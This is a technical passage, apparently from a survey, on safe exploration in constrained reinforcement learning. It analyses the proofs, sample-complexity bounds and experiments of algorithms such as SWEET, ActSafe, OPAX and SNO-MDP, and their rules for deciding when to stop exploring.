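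$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi \hat J_{r'}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat J_{c'}(\pi) + U(\pi) \le d'.$$

This policy stays within the new budget, with no excess of $\varepsilon$, because its true cost is at most the left-hand side of the test.

### Why data gathered under one constraint can serve another

When SWEET stops, it has checked that the error is small, but only for policies that satisfy the exploration constraint. The best policy for the new task may be one that the learner was never allowed to run. For the robot whose limit changes from collisions to noise, that could be a quiet route with many collisions.

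Huang and colleagues close this gap by mixing such a policy with the baseline. A slightly shortened form of their argument goes as follows. Let $\tilde\pi$ be the policy with the largest error of all, certified or not. At the start of an episode, toss a biased coin, follow $\tilde\pi$ with probability $\gamma$ and follow the baseline otherwise. In the estimated model there is an ordinary policy $\pi^\gamma$ that visits every state-action pair exactly as often as this mixture, so $\pi^\gamma$ is among the policies that the learner searches. Its estimated cost is the weighted average of the two costs:

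$$\hat J_c(\pi^\gamma) = (1-\gamma)\,\hat J_c(\pi_0) + \gamma\,\hat J_c(\tilde\pi).$$

A function is concave if its value for a mixture is at least the weighted average of its values for the parts. If $U$ is concave, then

$$U(\pi^\gamma) \ge (1-\gamma)\,U(\pi_0) + \gamma\,U(\tilde\pi) \ge \gamma\,U(\tilde\pi).$$

Write $F(\gamma)$ for the left-hand side of the cost test, $\hat J_c(\pi^\gamma) + U(\pi^\gamma)$. The baseline has passed its own test, so $F(0) \le d - \kappa/2$. If $F(1) \le d$, then $\tilde\pi$ passes the cost test and its error is at most $\theta$. Otherwise $F$ starts below $d$ and ends above it. Since $F$ is continuous, some weight $\gamma_0$ gives $F(\gamma_0) = d$. That mixture just passes, so its error is at most $\theta$, and concavity gives

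$$U(\tilde\pi) \le \frac{\theta}{\gamma_0}.$$

This helps only if $\gamma_0$ is not tiny. Between the weights 0 and $\gamma_0$, $F$ rises by at least $\kappa/2$. The estimated cost accounts for at most $\gamma_0$ of the rise, because costs lie between 0 and 1, and the error accounts for at most $\theta$. Hence $\gamma_0 \ge \kappa/2 - \theta$, and

$$U(\tilde\pi) \le \frac{\theta}{\kappa/2 - \theta}.$$

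With $\kappa = 0.2$ and $\theta = 0.001$, the error of every policy is at most about 0.01. The learner may never have run $\tilde\pi$ by itself, but a mixture containing about a tenth of it was safe to run, and the learner had accurate estimates for that mixture.

A second pass repeats the argument with the least costly policy in place of the baseline. The learner does not need to know this policy, since it appears only in the proof. Its error is small by the first pass, so it passes the cost test by a margin of nearly the full gap $\Delta$. The same steps then give $U(\tilde\pi) \le 1.2\,\theta/\Delta$, which is below $\eta$.

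It remains to show that the planned policy earns enough. The best policy $\pi^*$ for the new task may use its whole budget $d'$ and so fail the pessimistic test by up to $2\eta$. Mix it with the least costly policy under the new constraint, and give the latter a weight of $3\eta/\Delta_{\min}$. This lowers the cost by at least $3\eta$, so the mixture passes. Because no reward total exceeds 1, the mixture gives up at most $3\eta/\Delta_{\min}$. Errors in estimating the rewards of $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$ add at most $2\eta$. The total shortfall is

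$$\frac{3\eta}{\Delta_{\min}} + 2\eta \le \frac{5\eta}{\Delta_{\min}} \le \varepsilon.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\Delta_{\min} = 0.2$, $\eta$ is 0.004, and the mixture gives the cautious policy 6 per cent of the episodes.

The argument is sound for any concave error function, but the one in SWEET is not always concave. Huang and colleagues offer a proof that it is, working backwards through the episode, and a small case contradicts it. Take a fork whose two branches meet again at a junction. The left branch carries a bonus of 1 and the right branch almost none. At the junction, action $a$ carries almost no bonus and action $b$ a bonus of 1. The policies "left, then $a$" and "right, then $b$" both have a total of 1. An even mixture of them takes $b$ half of the time, so the total from the junction onwards is 0.5. On the left branch this makes 1.5, which the algorithm cuts to 1. On the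 right it makes 0.5. The average is 0.75, whereas a concave function would give at least 1. (The factor $1 + 1/T$, left out here, is too close to 1 in long episodes to change the outcome.)

Exploration is still safe, because the cost test needs only a valid error bound, but the guarantee for policies that the learner could not certify is no longer proven. If the algorithm did not cut the totals, a mixture's total would be the exact average of its policies' totals, and the square root would be concave. However, Huang and colleagues say that cutting the totals is critical to keeping the number of episodes low, so a repaired proof might need more episodes, particularly when episodes are long.

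### The rates without a constraint

The number of episodes that reward-free exploration takes without safety constraints is the baseline for measuring what safety adds. The rates given earlier for Jin and colleagues allowed a reward of up to 1 at every step. When the total reward in an episode is at most 1, an error of $\varepsilon$ corresponds to $T\varepsilon$ on the old scale, so each rate is divided by $T^2$. The table omits constants, logarithms and terms that matter only for large $\varepsilon$.

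| Result | Dynamics | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| First algorithm, by Jin and colleagues | may change at each step | $T^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ |
| RF-Express, by Ménard and colleagues | may change at each step | $TS^2A/\varepsilon^2$ |
| SSTP, from 2020 | the same at every step | $S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ |

One factor of $S$ comes from the number of pairs to visit and the other from the number of next states whose probabilities the learner must estimate for each pair. The factor $T$ in the second row arises because the learner must learn the dynamics separately for each step. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Du and Ji, 2020), the source of SSTP, showed that this factor shrinks to a logarithm when the dynamics are the same at every step.

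*Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) proves that when the transitions change from step to step, every reward-free method needs on the order of $TS^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes in the worst case. In the paper's construction, the learner can wait in the first state, and a later reward may require it to leave at one particular step and go to one particular place, so it must know the transitions accurately at every step when it might leave. A designer who can list a moderately large number of possible rewards in advance can reduce the number of episodes by a factor of $S$.

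RF-Express therefore has the best possible rate for changing dynamics, up to logarithmic factors. It is the right algorithm to compare SWEET with, because SWEET uses its bonus.

### What safety adds

Huang and colleagues state that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, SWEET explores safely, delivers an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy within the new budget, and uses at most

$$n^* = \tilde O\left( TSA\big(S + \log\tfrac1\delta\big)\left(\frac{1}{\Delta^2\eta^2} + \frac{1}{\kappa^2}\right)\right)$$

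exploration episodes, where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. The second term covers the episodes that run only the baseline. The first comes from a limit on how much uncertainty the learner can meet in total. A pair's bonus falls as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on with each visit, and a thousand such terms add up to only about 7.5. If every episode had an error above $\theta$, the sum of the bonuses would grow in proportion to the number of episodes and soon exceed this limit. Exploration must therefore stop, after a number of episodes proportional to $1/\theta^2$.

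Huang and colleagues work out three cases:

| Case | Episodes |
|---|---|
| No constraint at any time | $TS^2A/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Constraint during exploration only | $\dfrac{TS^2A}{\Delta^2}\left(\dfrac{1}{\varepsilon^2} + \dfrac{1}{\kappa^2}\right)$ |
| Different constraints in exploration and planning | $\dfrac{TS^2A}{\Delta^2}\left(\dfrac{1}{\varepsilon^2\Delta_{\min}^2} + \dfrac{1}{\kappa^2}\right)$ |

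The rate in the first row equals that of RF-Express. In the other two rows, the number of episodes still grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ when $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The paper's title claims on this basis that safe exploration "incurs nearly no additional sample complexity". The claim treats the margins as constants, and the constants can be large.

Suppose the least costly policy stays 0.2 below the exploration budget, so $\Delta = 0.2$. The leading term is then $1/0.2^2 = 25$ times as large as without a constraint. If planning has a different constraint that also leaves a gap of only 0.2, so that $\Delta_{\min} = 0.2$, the factor can reach $25 \times 25 = 625$. With 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the formulas give about 8 billion episodes without a constraint, 200 billion with one during exploration, and 5 trillion with different constraints during exploration and planning.

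The baseline's margin $\kappa$ does not multiply the $1/\varepsilon^2$ term, so for very small $\varepsilon$ a cautious baseline and a barely safe one lead to similar totals. For moderate accuracy, $\kappa$ matters a great deal. When the constraint applies only during exploration, the threshold depends on the smaller of $\varepsilon/2$ and $\kappa/16$. With $\kappa = 0.2$, accepting an error of 0.1 instead of 0.025 therefore does not lower the bound.

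All of these figures are upper limits, so safe exploration may need fewer episodes. Huang and colleagues do not prove that every safe method needs a factor of $1/\Delta^2$ more. Simple counting suggests a smaller factor, because a learner that can devote only a fifth of its episodes to an uncertain route needs five times as many episodes to see it equally often, not 25 times. The constants hidden in $\tilde O$ are also very large. The proof's limit on the baseline-only phase has a constant of about 330,000, before logarithms. For a toy problem with 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, a baseline margin of 0.2 and $\delta = 0.05$, that limit is more than ten trillion episodes. The main text of the paper reports no experiments that would show how many SWEET actually uses.

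The margins matter more when there are too many states to count. Low-rank-SWEET, a second version of the algorithm, handles problems in which $q$ hidden features determine the transition probabilities. It must try random actions at two steps of each episode, each time with probability $\kappa/6$, which can use up to a third of the baseline's margin. When only exploration has a constraint, its leading term is $T^3q^4A^2/(\kappa^2\Delta^2\varepsilon^2)$. Here $\kappa$ does affect the term in $1/\varepsilon^2$, and when both margins are 0.2, they multiply that term by 625.

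## Exploring safely in continuous control

SWEET's counts don't help a robot whose position and speed can take any value, because it almost never returns to exactly the same state. The robot needs a model that can predict the effect of an action in one state from what happened in similar states. ActSafe, by As and colleagues, uses such a model. Like SWEET, ActSafe ignores the reward while exploring and runs the most informative policy it can certify as safe.

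### A model that learns from similar states

The theoretical version of ActSafe uses a Gaussian process. The designer chooses a kernel $k(x,x')$, which expresses how similar the dynamics should be at two state-action pairs $x$ and $x'$. After $n$ episodes, the model predicts coordinate $j$ of the next state with the following mean and variance:

$$\mu_{n,j}(x) = \mathbf{k}_n(x)^\top(\mathbf{K}_n + \sigma^2 \mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{y}_{n,j},$$

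$$\sigma_{n,j}^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}_n(x)^\top(\mathbf{K}_n + \sigma^2 \mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{k}_n(x).$$

Here $\mathbf{k}_n(x)$ lists the similarity of $x$ to every pair the robot has tried, and $\mathbf{K}_n$ contains the similarities between those pairs. The vector $\mathbf{y}_{n,j}$ lists the next states the robot observed, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise.

In this example, the kernel equals 1 for identical pairs and the noise variance is 0.1. The robot has tried one pair and observed the value 1.

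| Similarity to the pair it tried | Predicted mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the same pair) | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

The observation changes the prediction for similar pairs less than for the observed pair, and doesn't change it for pairs with no similarity. The observed value affects the predicted mean but not the variance, so the learner can calculate before an episode how much a given route would reduce its uncertainty.

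To get a calibrated model, the learner multiplies the standard deviation by $\beta_n$. As and colleagues rely on a proof that a suitable $\beta_n$ exists, and Vignola and colleagues give a formula:

$$\beta_n = B + \sqrt{2\big(\gamma_{nT} + 1 + \ln(d_s/\delta)\big)}.$$

There are $d_s$ state coordinates, and $\gamma_{nT}$ is the most information that $nT$ steps could supply about the dynamics. The constant $B$ is the designer's bound on the complexity of the dynamics, and a larger $B$ allows more abrupt changes from one state to the next. With $B = 2$, $\gamma_{nT} = 20$, two coordinates and $\delta = 0.05$, the band extends 9 standard deviations to either side. If the correct value of $B$ is 5, the band should extend 12, and the narrower band may miss the true dynamics. Engineers have no established way to derive $B$ from what they know about a machine.

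### OPAX: exploring without a constraint

ActSafe takes its method of exploration from OPAX, an algorithm with no safety constraint. Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems*, wanted a model good enough for tasks that nobody had specified yet. They measure the value of an episode by its information gain, the amount by which the observations reduce the uncertainty about $f^*$. They prove that this gain is at most

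$$\frac12 \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\sum_{j} \log\Big(1 + \frac{\sigma_{n-1,j}^2(s_t,a_t)}{\sigma^2}\Big).$$

OPAX looks for the policy with the largest expected sum of contributions from its steps. A step contributes more if the model's uncertainty there is large compared with the noise. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, a step with an uncertainty of 0.1 contributes 0.35, and a step with an uncertainty of 1 contributes 2.3.

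To compute that sum, the learner has to predict which states a policy will visit, and it doesn't know the dynamics. OPAX resolves this optimistically. At each imagined step, the planner chooses an action and also a vector $\eta$, with entries between $-1$ and $1$, that sets where in the error band the next state falls:

$$s_{t+1} = \mu_{n-1}(s_t,a_t) + \beta_{n-1}\,\sigma_{n-1}(s_t,a_t)\,\eta(s_t) + w_t,$$

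where the product of $\sigma_{n-1}$ and $\eta$ is taken coordinate by coordinate. An ordinary planner can treat $\eta$ as extra actions. If an unfamiliar region might be within reach, the planner assumes that it is, and the robot tries to get there. If the robot fails, the new data correct the model.

On a simulated pendulum, OPAX reduced the model's uncertainty faster than random actions did. Sukhija and colleagues then used the models learned on several simulated robots to plan for tasks that were not used during exploration. OPAX did much better on these tasks than H-UCRL, an algorithm that explores to maximize one particular reward, and it matched H-UCRL on the tasks H-UCRL was trained for. With a Gaussian process, however, planning with the best-guess model reduced uncertainty about as well as optimistic planning did, so the main argument for the optimistic planner is the convergence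 proof.

### How ActSafe enlarges the safe policy set

ActSafe searches for uncertainty in the same way, but only among the policies in a certified set $\mathcal{S}_n$. The set starts as the safe seed $\mathcal{S}_0$. Write $P_n(\pi)$ for a policy's worst-case cost over $\mathcal{M}_n$, the set of models that lie within the error bands of every episode so far. The learner adds a policy $\pi$ to the set if it finds a policy $\pi'$ already in the set such that

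$$P_n(\pi') + D(\pi,\pi') \le d.$$

The distance $D(\pi,\pi')$ is an upper limit on how much the expected cost can rise when the robot switches from $\pi'$ to $\pi$:

$$D(\pi,\pi') = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \min\{L_c\,\Delta_t,\ 2C_{\max}\} + T C_{\max}\min\Big\{\frac{L_f\,\Delta_t}{\sigma},\ 1\Big\}\Big).$$

Here $\Delta_t = \|\pi'(s_t) - \pi(s_t)\|$ is the distance between the two policies' actions in state $s_t$, and $C_{\max}$ is the highest possible cost of one step. The constants $L_c$ and $L_f$ bound how fast the cost and the dynamics change.

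The first term covers the immediate effect of a different action, such as pressing a little harder against a table. The second covers the later consequences of reaching a different next state, since the rest of the episode could then incur a constraint cost of up to $TC_{\max}$. The noise appears in the denominator because it makes the next states under the two policies overlap more. If the two actions move the robot to points 1 millimetre apart but the noise scatters it by 10 centimetres, the policies lead to almost the same range of next states.

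The distance grows quickly with the length of the episode. Suppose an episode has 20 steps with a cost of at most 1 per step, $L_c = L_f = 1$, $\sigma = 0.1$, and the actions of two policies differ by 0.001 in every state. Each step then adds 0.001 for the immediate effect and $20 \times 0.01 = 0.2$ for the consequences, so $D$ is about 4. With a budget of 10, the learner can use one policy to certify the other only if the first has a worst-case cost below about 6. With 1,000 steps, the same difference in actions gives a distance of about 10,000, ten times the highest possible episode cost.

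More data do not shrink $D$, which depends on the constants and the true dynamics. They shrink $P_n(\pi')$ towards the true cost of $\pi'$, and this leaves more of the budget for the distance term. To expand its set, ActSafe therefore has to reduce its uncertainty about policies that it has already certified. In each exploration episode it runs

$$\pi_n = \arg\max_{\pi \in \mathcal{S}_n}\ \max_{f \in \mathcal{M}_n}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,f}\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \|\sigma_{n-1}(s_t,\pi(s_t))\|\Big).$$

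ActSafe replaces the logarithms in OPAX's sum with the length of the uncertainty vector. It evaluates a policy under two different imagined models, one for cost and one for information. For a route near an unfamiliar patch of floor, it estimates the cost by assuming that the robot skids into the furniture if any plausible model allows it, and the information gained by assuming that the robot reaches the patch and learns from it.

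### Why a learner that only seeks reward can get stuck

A learner that always ran the most rewarding certified policy would be safe, but it might never certify the best policy. Suppose the budget is 10 and a robot can cross a room in three ways. The rewards are known, but the amount a rug on the floor slips is not.

| Policy | Reward | Uncertainty along the route | Worst-case cost | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
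| Along the wall | 5 | 0.1 | 2 | yes |
| Slowly over the rug | 3 | 2.0 | 6 | yes |
| Quickly over the rug | 10 | 2.4 | above 10 | no |

Let the distance between the two rug policies be 5. The learner cannot certify the quick one, since $6 + 5 = 11$ exceeds the budget, and the wall route is too different to help. ActSafe runs the slow rug policy because it should yield the most information. If the rug turns out to grip well, the worst-case cost of the slow policy might fall to 4. The sum would then be $4 + 5 = 9$, which is within the budget, so the learner could certify the quick policy, which earns 10.

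The reward-seeking learner takes the wall route, learns nothing about the rug, and faces the same choice in the next episode, so the sum stays at 11 forever. Optimism about rewards doesn't help, because the learner may only run certified policies and the wall route is the most rewarding of those. As and colleagues make the same point about Thompson sampling, in which the learner draws one plausible model at random and acts as if it were true.

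This trap exists only when the informative policies differ from the rewarding ones. Vignola and colleagues found that, on the pendulum, the reward-seeking policy was informative enough in the first episode, so requiring further exploration made little difference.

ActSafe can get stuck too, if the safe policies form separate groups. A robot may be able to pass a pillar safely on the left or on the right, while every route in between hits it. A learner that starts with left-hand routes and expands only to neighbouring ones will never certify the right-hand routes. Sukhija, Turchetta and Lindner (2023) illustrate this for SafeOpt, an older method that adjusts a controller's settings. If it starts in one of two separate safe regions, it cannot reach the better optimum in the other. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) describes this as a limit on any algorithm,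 at least where discovering the other group would require running possibly unsafe policies.

### Why every exploration episode is safe

The safety proof is a short induction. Suppose the model is calibrated, which is true with probability at least $1-\delta$. Every policy in $\mathcal{S}_0$ is safe by assumption. Now suppose every policy in $\mathcal{S}_{n-1}$ is safe, and the learner adds $\pi$ because of its neighbour $\pi'$. Then

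$$J_c(\pi) \le J_c(\pi') + D(\pi,\pi') \le P_n(\pi') + D(\pi,\pi') \le d.$$

The first inequality holds because $D$ limits the rise in cost. The second holds because the real dynamics are among the plausible models, so the worst-case cost is at least the real cost. The third is the condition for adding a policy to $\mathcal{S}_n$. Every policy in $\mathcal{S}_n$ is therefore safe, and ActSafe runs only these policies. Calibration covers all episodes at once, so the probability of failure remains $\delta$ however long exploration lasts.

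Each step of the proof depends on assumptions that the designer has to justify:

- The induction starts from a seed whose policies really are safe.
- The second inequality needs dynamics that fit the chosen kernel, with a complexity of at most $B$.
- The first inequality needs costs and dynamics that change no faster than $L_c$ and $L_f$, policies that are continuous, and Gaussian noise with the same spread everywhere.

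The rule uses $L_c$ and $L_f$, so the designer must know their values or at least upper bounds on them. Wendl and colleagues state this requirement for SOOPER.

According to As and colleagues, their framework extends to other kinds of noise with light tails, but this can weaken the guarantee considerably. Without Gaussian noise, small differences between two trajectories can grow at every step. In the corresponding result for OPAX, the factor $\beta$ in the bound on the remaining uncertainty becomes $\beta^T$, where $T$ is the number of steps. With $\beta = 2$ and $T = 20$, the factor increases from 2 to about a million.

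Like the constraint itself, the theorem limits only the expected cost, so a single run can still cost more than $d$.

The proof also assumes that the learner can do some very hard computations. The learner would have to find the exact worst case over infinitely many models, search through all continuous policies, and average $D$ over trajectories in the true system, which it does not know. It could replace this average with an upper bound based on the largest difference between the two policies in any state, but that would slow the expansion further. As and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is difficult to implement in this form and treat it as a guide for a practical version.

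### The practical version

The practical version drops the neighbour rule and applies the pessimistic cost test directly to each policy. The test uses the set $\mathcal{Q}_n$ of models that are plausible after the latest episode, and the policies that pass form the set $\hat{\mathcal{S}}_n$. The learner no longer needs a distance between policies or a stored list of them. It can use a planner to search for the most informative policy, with the test as a constraint.

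As and colleagues are right that $\hat{\mathcal{S}}_n$ is safe, but they describe it as a subset of $\mathcal{S}_n$, which it need not be. Suppose the cost is the energy a robot uses. Standing still uses no energy in any plausible model, so it passes the direct test. If every seed policy moves vigorously, standing still may be too far from all of them for the neighbour rule to add it. The direct test is safe even when the sets are not nested, because the true cost cannot exceed the worst case if the true dynamics are in $\mathcal{Q}_n$. It can even certify policies on the far side of a gap if data from the near side make their cost predictable.

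To run the algorithm, As and colleagues had to approximate the test. They used one approximation for small problems with Gaussian processes and another for control from camera images.

For small problems, the planner proposes a sequence of actions and simulates it with several particles, which are imagined copies of the robot. At each step, it samples every particle's next state from the model's prediction. The planner takes the highest cost among the particles as the worst case and subtracts a large penalty from the objective if that cost exceeds the budget.

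These particles can miss the true worst case. Suppose the real robot drifts one standard deviation to the right of the prediction at each of 20 steps, ending 20 standard deviations off course. Each particle gets a new random error at every step, so its errors partly cancel. After 20 steps the typical error is $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$ standard deviations, and the largest rightward error among 30 particles is usually about 9. Vignola and colleagues, who use 30 samples to match the earlier work, note that their theory does not cover this sampling method either. In their tests on Pendulum and Cartpole, however, it caused no violations and earned about as much reward as two methods that keep each imagined model consistent throughout an episode.

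For camera images, several neural networks replace the Gaussian process, which becomes too slow with large amounts of data. Each network compresses the images into an internal state and predicts how that state will change. The method uses how much their predictions differ as $\sigma_n$, both to find informative policies and to compute the tuned cost penalty $\lambda\|\sigma_n\|$. The policy has about 750,000 parameters, whereas earlier methods with safety proofs could handle only a few.

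The planner, LBSGD, uses a logarithmic barrier to keep the policy within the constraint. It adds a term proportional to $\log(d - C)$ to the objective, where $d$ is the cost budget and $C$ is the penalised cost estimate. The barrier pushes the policy back more strongly as $C$ approaches $d$. With a budget of 25, the slope of the logarithm has magnitude 0.1 at a cost of 15, 1 at 24 and 10 at 24.9.

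As and colleagues compared LBSGD with an augmented Lagrangian method, which is common but does not guarantee that the constraint holds during optimisation. Both planners began with the same warm-up data. The augmented Lagrangian planner did not satisfy the constraint throughout learning. LBSGD had far fewer unsafe episodes but earned slightly less reward.

Little of the safety proof survives these changes:

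| What the proof relies on | Small problems | Camera images |
|---|---|---|
| The learner observes the state | yes | no, the networks infer it from images |
| Error bands that contain the true dynamics | Gaussian process, sampled without the factor $\beta_n$ | disagreement between networks |
| The exact worst-case cost | highest cost among the particles | average cost plus a tuned penalty |
| A planner that returns only certified policies | large penalty for exceeding the budget | LBSGD, with estimates that break one of its assumptions |

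The assumption in the last row is that the planner's estimates of costs and their gradients are right on average, which As and colleagues say they cannot formally ensure. In the camera version, they also define the plausible models as the trained networks themselves. The true dynamics will almost never exactly match any of these few networks, so even an exact worst case over them would prove nothing about the real robot's safety. Vignola and colleagues object more generally that such heuristics sacrifice the original guarantees. Evidence that the practical version is safe therefore has to come from experiments.

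### Pendulum and Cartpole

The experiments closest to the theory use two standard control tasks. In Pendulum, a motor must swing a rod upright, with the speed limit of 6 and the zero budget described earlier. In Cartpole, a cart moves along a track to swing up an attached pole. The cost is how far the cart goes beyond 0.5 from the centre, and the budget is 0.75 per episode.

As and colleagues compared ActSafe with OPAX and with the version of ActSafe that used the best-guess model instead of pessimism. Only ActSafe incurred no cost over the ten episodes of exploration. Plots of the pendulum after 1, 3, 7 and 10 episodes show that ActSafe and OPAX both covered the range of angles and speeds well, but OPAX exceeded the speed limit. Since the version without pessimism differed from ActSafe only in how it judged cost, the result is good evidence that pessimism prevented the violations.

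The evidence is clearer for Pendulum, where any cost exceeds the budget, than for Cartpole, where As and colleagues report the total cost instead of the excess over the budget. A learner could stay within the Cartpole budget of 0.75 in every episode and still accumulate up to 7.5 over ten episodes, so a positive total doesn't prove a violation. ActSafe's total on Cartpole was zero, which is better than the constraint requires.

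Because of that caution, ActSafe earned the least reward when the learners then used their models to plan a swing-up. Part of its gap to OPAX may come from the constraint itself, which OPAX doesn't have. ActSafe may also be more pessimistic than necessary. Vignola and colleagues ran ActSafe and their own algorithm on versions of these tasks, and their algorithm stayed safe with smaller safety margins than ActSafe's. Following As and colleagues, they gave the learner recorded data before it started on Cartpole, but Pendulum needed none.

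In a harder task, a simulated humanoid robot uses camera images to walk through a field of poles, and incurs a cost of 1 for each pole it hits and for falling. The practical version of ActSafe, which started from a ready-made walking controller, again broke the constraint much less often than OPAX and earned a comparable reward. In another camera-based task, navigation with sparse rewards, ActSafe exceeded the cost budget once.

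A constraint can speed up exploration. In a version of Cartpole with sparse rewards, ActSafe learned enough in 1 million steps of exploration to find a good policy, while OPAX failed after 1 million steps but succeeded after 1.25 million. According to As and colleagues, ActSafe reached the rewarding states sooner because it had a smaller region to search, whereas OPAX also spent time on unsafe states. This advantage depends on the rewarding states being inside the safe region, as they were in this task.

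## When to stop exploring and which policy to commit to

A designer who stopped OPAX after 1 million steps on sparse Cartpole would have committed to a useless policy, although 250,000 more steps were enough to find a useful one. Exploring for too long loses reward, because each unnecessary episode earns less than the policy the learner could already have chosen. An explore-then-commit learner therefore needs one rule for when to stop exploring and another for choosing a policy from the data.

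### Fixing the length in advance

The simplest stopping rule is to explore for a fixed number of episodes, $n^*$. ActSafe, by As and colleagues, provably finds a near-optimal policy if $n^*$ is large enough, and the next section explains how large. To calculate $n^*$, a designer needs to know the noise level, the width of the error bands, how much information the data can supply, and $m$, the number of rounds in which the safe policy set has to grow. An engineer can measure a motor's noise but can't know $m$ in advance, because it depends on how far the still unknown best policy is from the safe seed.

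As and colleagues set the length of the exploration phase by hand. The learners explored for ten episodes on Pendulum and the basic Cartpole task, and for 1 million steps, or 1,000 episodes, on sparse Cartpole. A designer can try several lengths in a simulator, but on a physical robot each trial would require another exploration phase, so searching for a good $n^*$ could take more episodes than it saves.

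A designer can also tie the length of exploration to the total running time. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues, 2026) does this for a bandit with constraints. Its algorithm, ExpOpt-ConOMD, first pulls each of $K$ arms about $T^\beta$ times, where $T$ is the number of rounds (not steps in an episode) and the designer picks $\beta$ between 0 and 1. It then optimises over the random mixtures of arms that might satisfy the constraints.

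The difficulty is that the constraints may shift while the algorithm runs. The number $C$ measures the total shift over all rounds. If an early shift makes a good arm look unsafe, the learner may exclude it and never gather the data that would correct the mistake. After $k$ pulls of an arm, the shift can distort its average by at most about $C/k$, so longer exploration dilutes the error. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound on cumulative regret is

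$$K T^{\beta} + \sqrt{KT} + \frac{C}{\rho}\,T^{1-\beta}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the margin by which the safest arm meets the constraints in every round. A larger $\beta$ raises the first term, which is the price of exploring, and lowers the last. With 10,000 rounds and five arms, the two terms are as follows:

| $\beta$ | Pulls per arm | Price of exploring | Price of the shift if $C/\rho = 10$ | Price of the shift if $C/\rho = 100$ |
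|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 10 | 50 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 1/2 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 3/4 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 100 | 1,000 |

Of these three values, $\beta = 1/2$ gives the lowest total for the smaller shift and $\beta = 3/4$ for the larger one. The learner doesn't know $C$, so the designer has to guess. Exploration only increases constraint violations in the bound. It adds as much as $KT^\beta$ to their total, because the learner pulls every arm, including the unsafe ones. A learner that must stay safe in every episode can't use this schedule.

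### Stopping when little uncertainty is left

Other algorithms use the data they collect to decide when to stop exploring. SWEET, for example, stops once even its most uncertain certified policy has a small error. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) applies a similar test to states. Its algorithm, SNO-MDP, is for problems where the result of each action is known but the agent has to learn which states are safe. A Mars rover faces this problem if it can steer precisely but hasn't yet measured the slopes around it.

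The rover moves on a grid. Each cell $s$ has an unknown reward $r(s)$ and an unknown safety value $g(s)$, and the rover may only enter cells with $g(s) \ge h$. This is a limit at every step, not a budget for the whole episode. One Gaussian process estimates the rewards and another the safety values. Let $l(s)$ and $u(s)$ be the lower and upper ends of the error band for $g(s)$, and let $L$ be the fastest rate at which safety can change with distance. A new cell $s$ passes the safety check if some certified cell $s'$ satisfies

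$$l(s') - L\cdot\text{distance}(s,s') \ge h.$$

The rover must also be able to reach the new cell from the certified region and get back through safe cells. Using $u$ in place of $l$ gives a larger, optimistic region, which contains the cells that may still turn out to be safe.

Suppose slopes above 25° are unsafe and the slope changes by at most 5° from one cell to the next. The rover knows that the slope of its own cell is between 15° and 19°. The next cell has a slope of at most 24°, so it passes. The cell after that could have a slope of 29°, so it fails, but it would pass if the rover's own cell turned out to have a slope of exactly 15°. A cell where a better measurement might certify new ground is called an expander. SNO-MDP sends the rover to the expander with the widest error band, measures there and updates both regions. With $G$ for the set of expanders, exploration ends when

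$$\max_{s\in G}\big(u(s)-l(s)\big) \le \varepsilon_g.$$

In the second phase, the rover maximises reward within the certified region. Its reward estimates are still uncertain, so it adds a bonus to uncertain cells and keeps learning. SNO-MDP thus commits to a region when it switches phases and settles on a policy later.

The designer chooses the tolerance $\varepsilon_g$. Wachi and Sui's bound on the length of exploration grows at least as fast as $1/\varepsilon_g^2$, and it also grows with the number of safe cells and the travel time between them. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) presents CoLSAFE-MDP, which also expands a certified region before optimizing reward. Its test is stricter because the uncertainty must fall below the tolerance everywhere in the certified region, not only at the expanders.

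*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) uses a data-driven test only to find a baseline policy that is safe by a margin. The learner explores while a gap in its estimates exceeds $\rho/2$, and the resulting baseline has a margin of at least $\rho/2$. Exploration takes at most on the order of $T^2S^2A/\rho^2$ episodes.

None of these tests depends on reward. A rover that follows them will keep measuring the edge of a barren slope until it has mapped that edge precisely, even if nothing beyond it is worth visiting.

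### Stopping when exploration can no longer pay

Wachi and Sui address this with a second test, Early Stopping of Exploration of Safety (ES²). The rover assumes that every cell in the optimistic region is safe. It assigns the lowest plausible reward to each certified cell and the highest plausible reward to each uncertain one, which makes leaving the certified region look as attractive as possible. It then computes the best policy under these assumptions. If that policy never leaves the certified region when started from any certified cell, exploration stops.

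Take a grid with two rows and three columns, where the rover can stay put or move to an adjacent cell. The table gives the range of plausible rewards per step:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | certified, 6 to 8 | certified, 2 to 4 | uncertain, 1 to 9 |
| Row 2 | certified, 3 to 5 | unsafe | unsafe |

Suppose each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, so a reward of $r$ at every step is worth $10r$ in total. In the imagined world, staying in the top left cell is worth 60 and staying in the uncertain cell is worth 90. From the middle cell of the top row, the best move is into the uncertain cell, so the test fails and the rover keeps exploring.

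Suppose further measurements in the middle cell show that the reward in the uncertain cell next to it is at most 5, so staying in the uncertain cell is worth at most 50. The best plan from every certified cell is now to go to the top left corner and stay there. The rover therefore stops exploring without finding out whether the uncertain cell is safe, because that cell can't be worth more than the corner.

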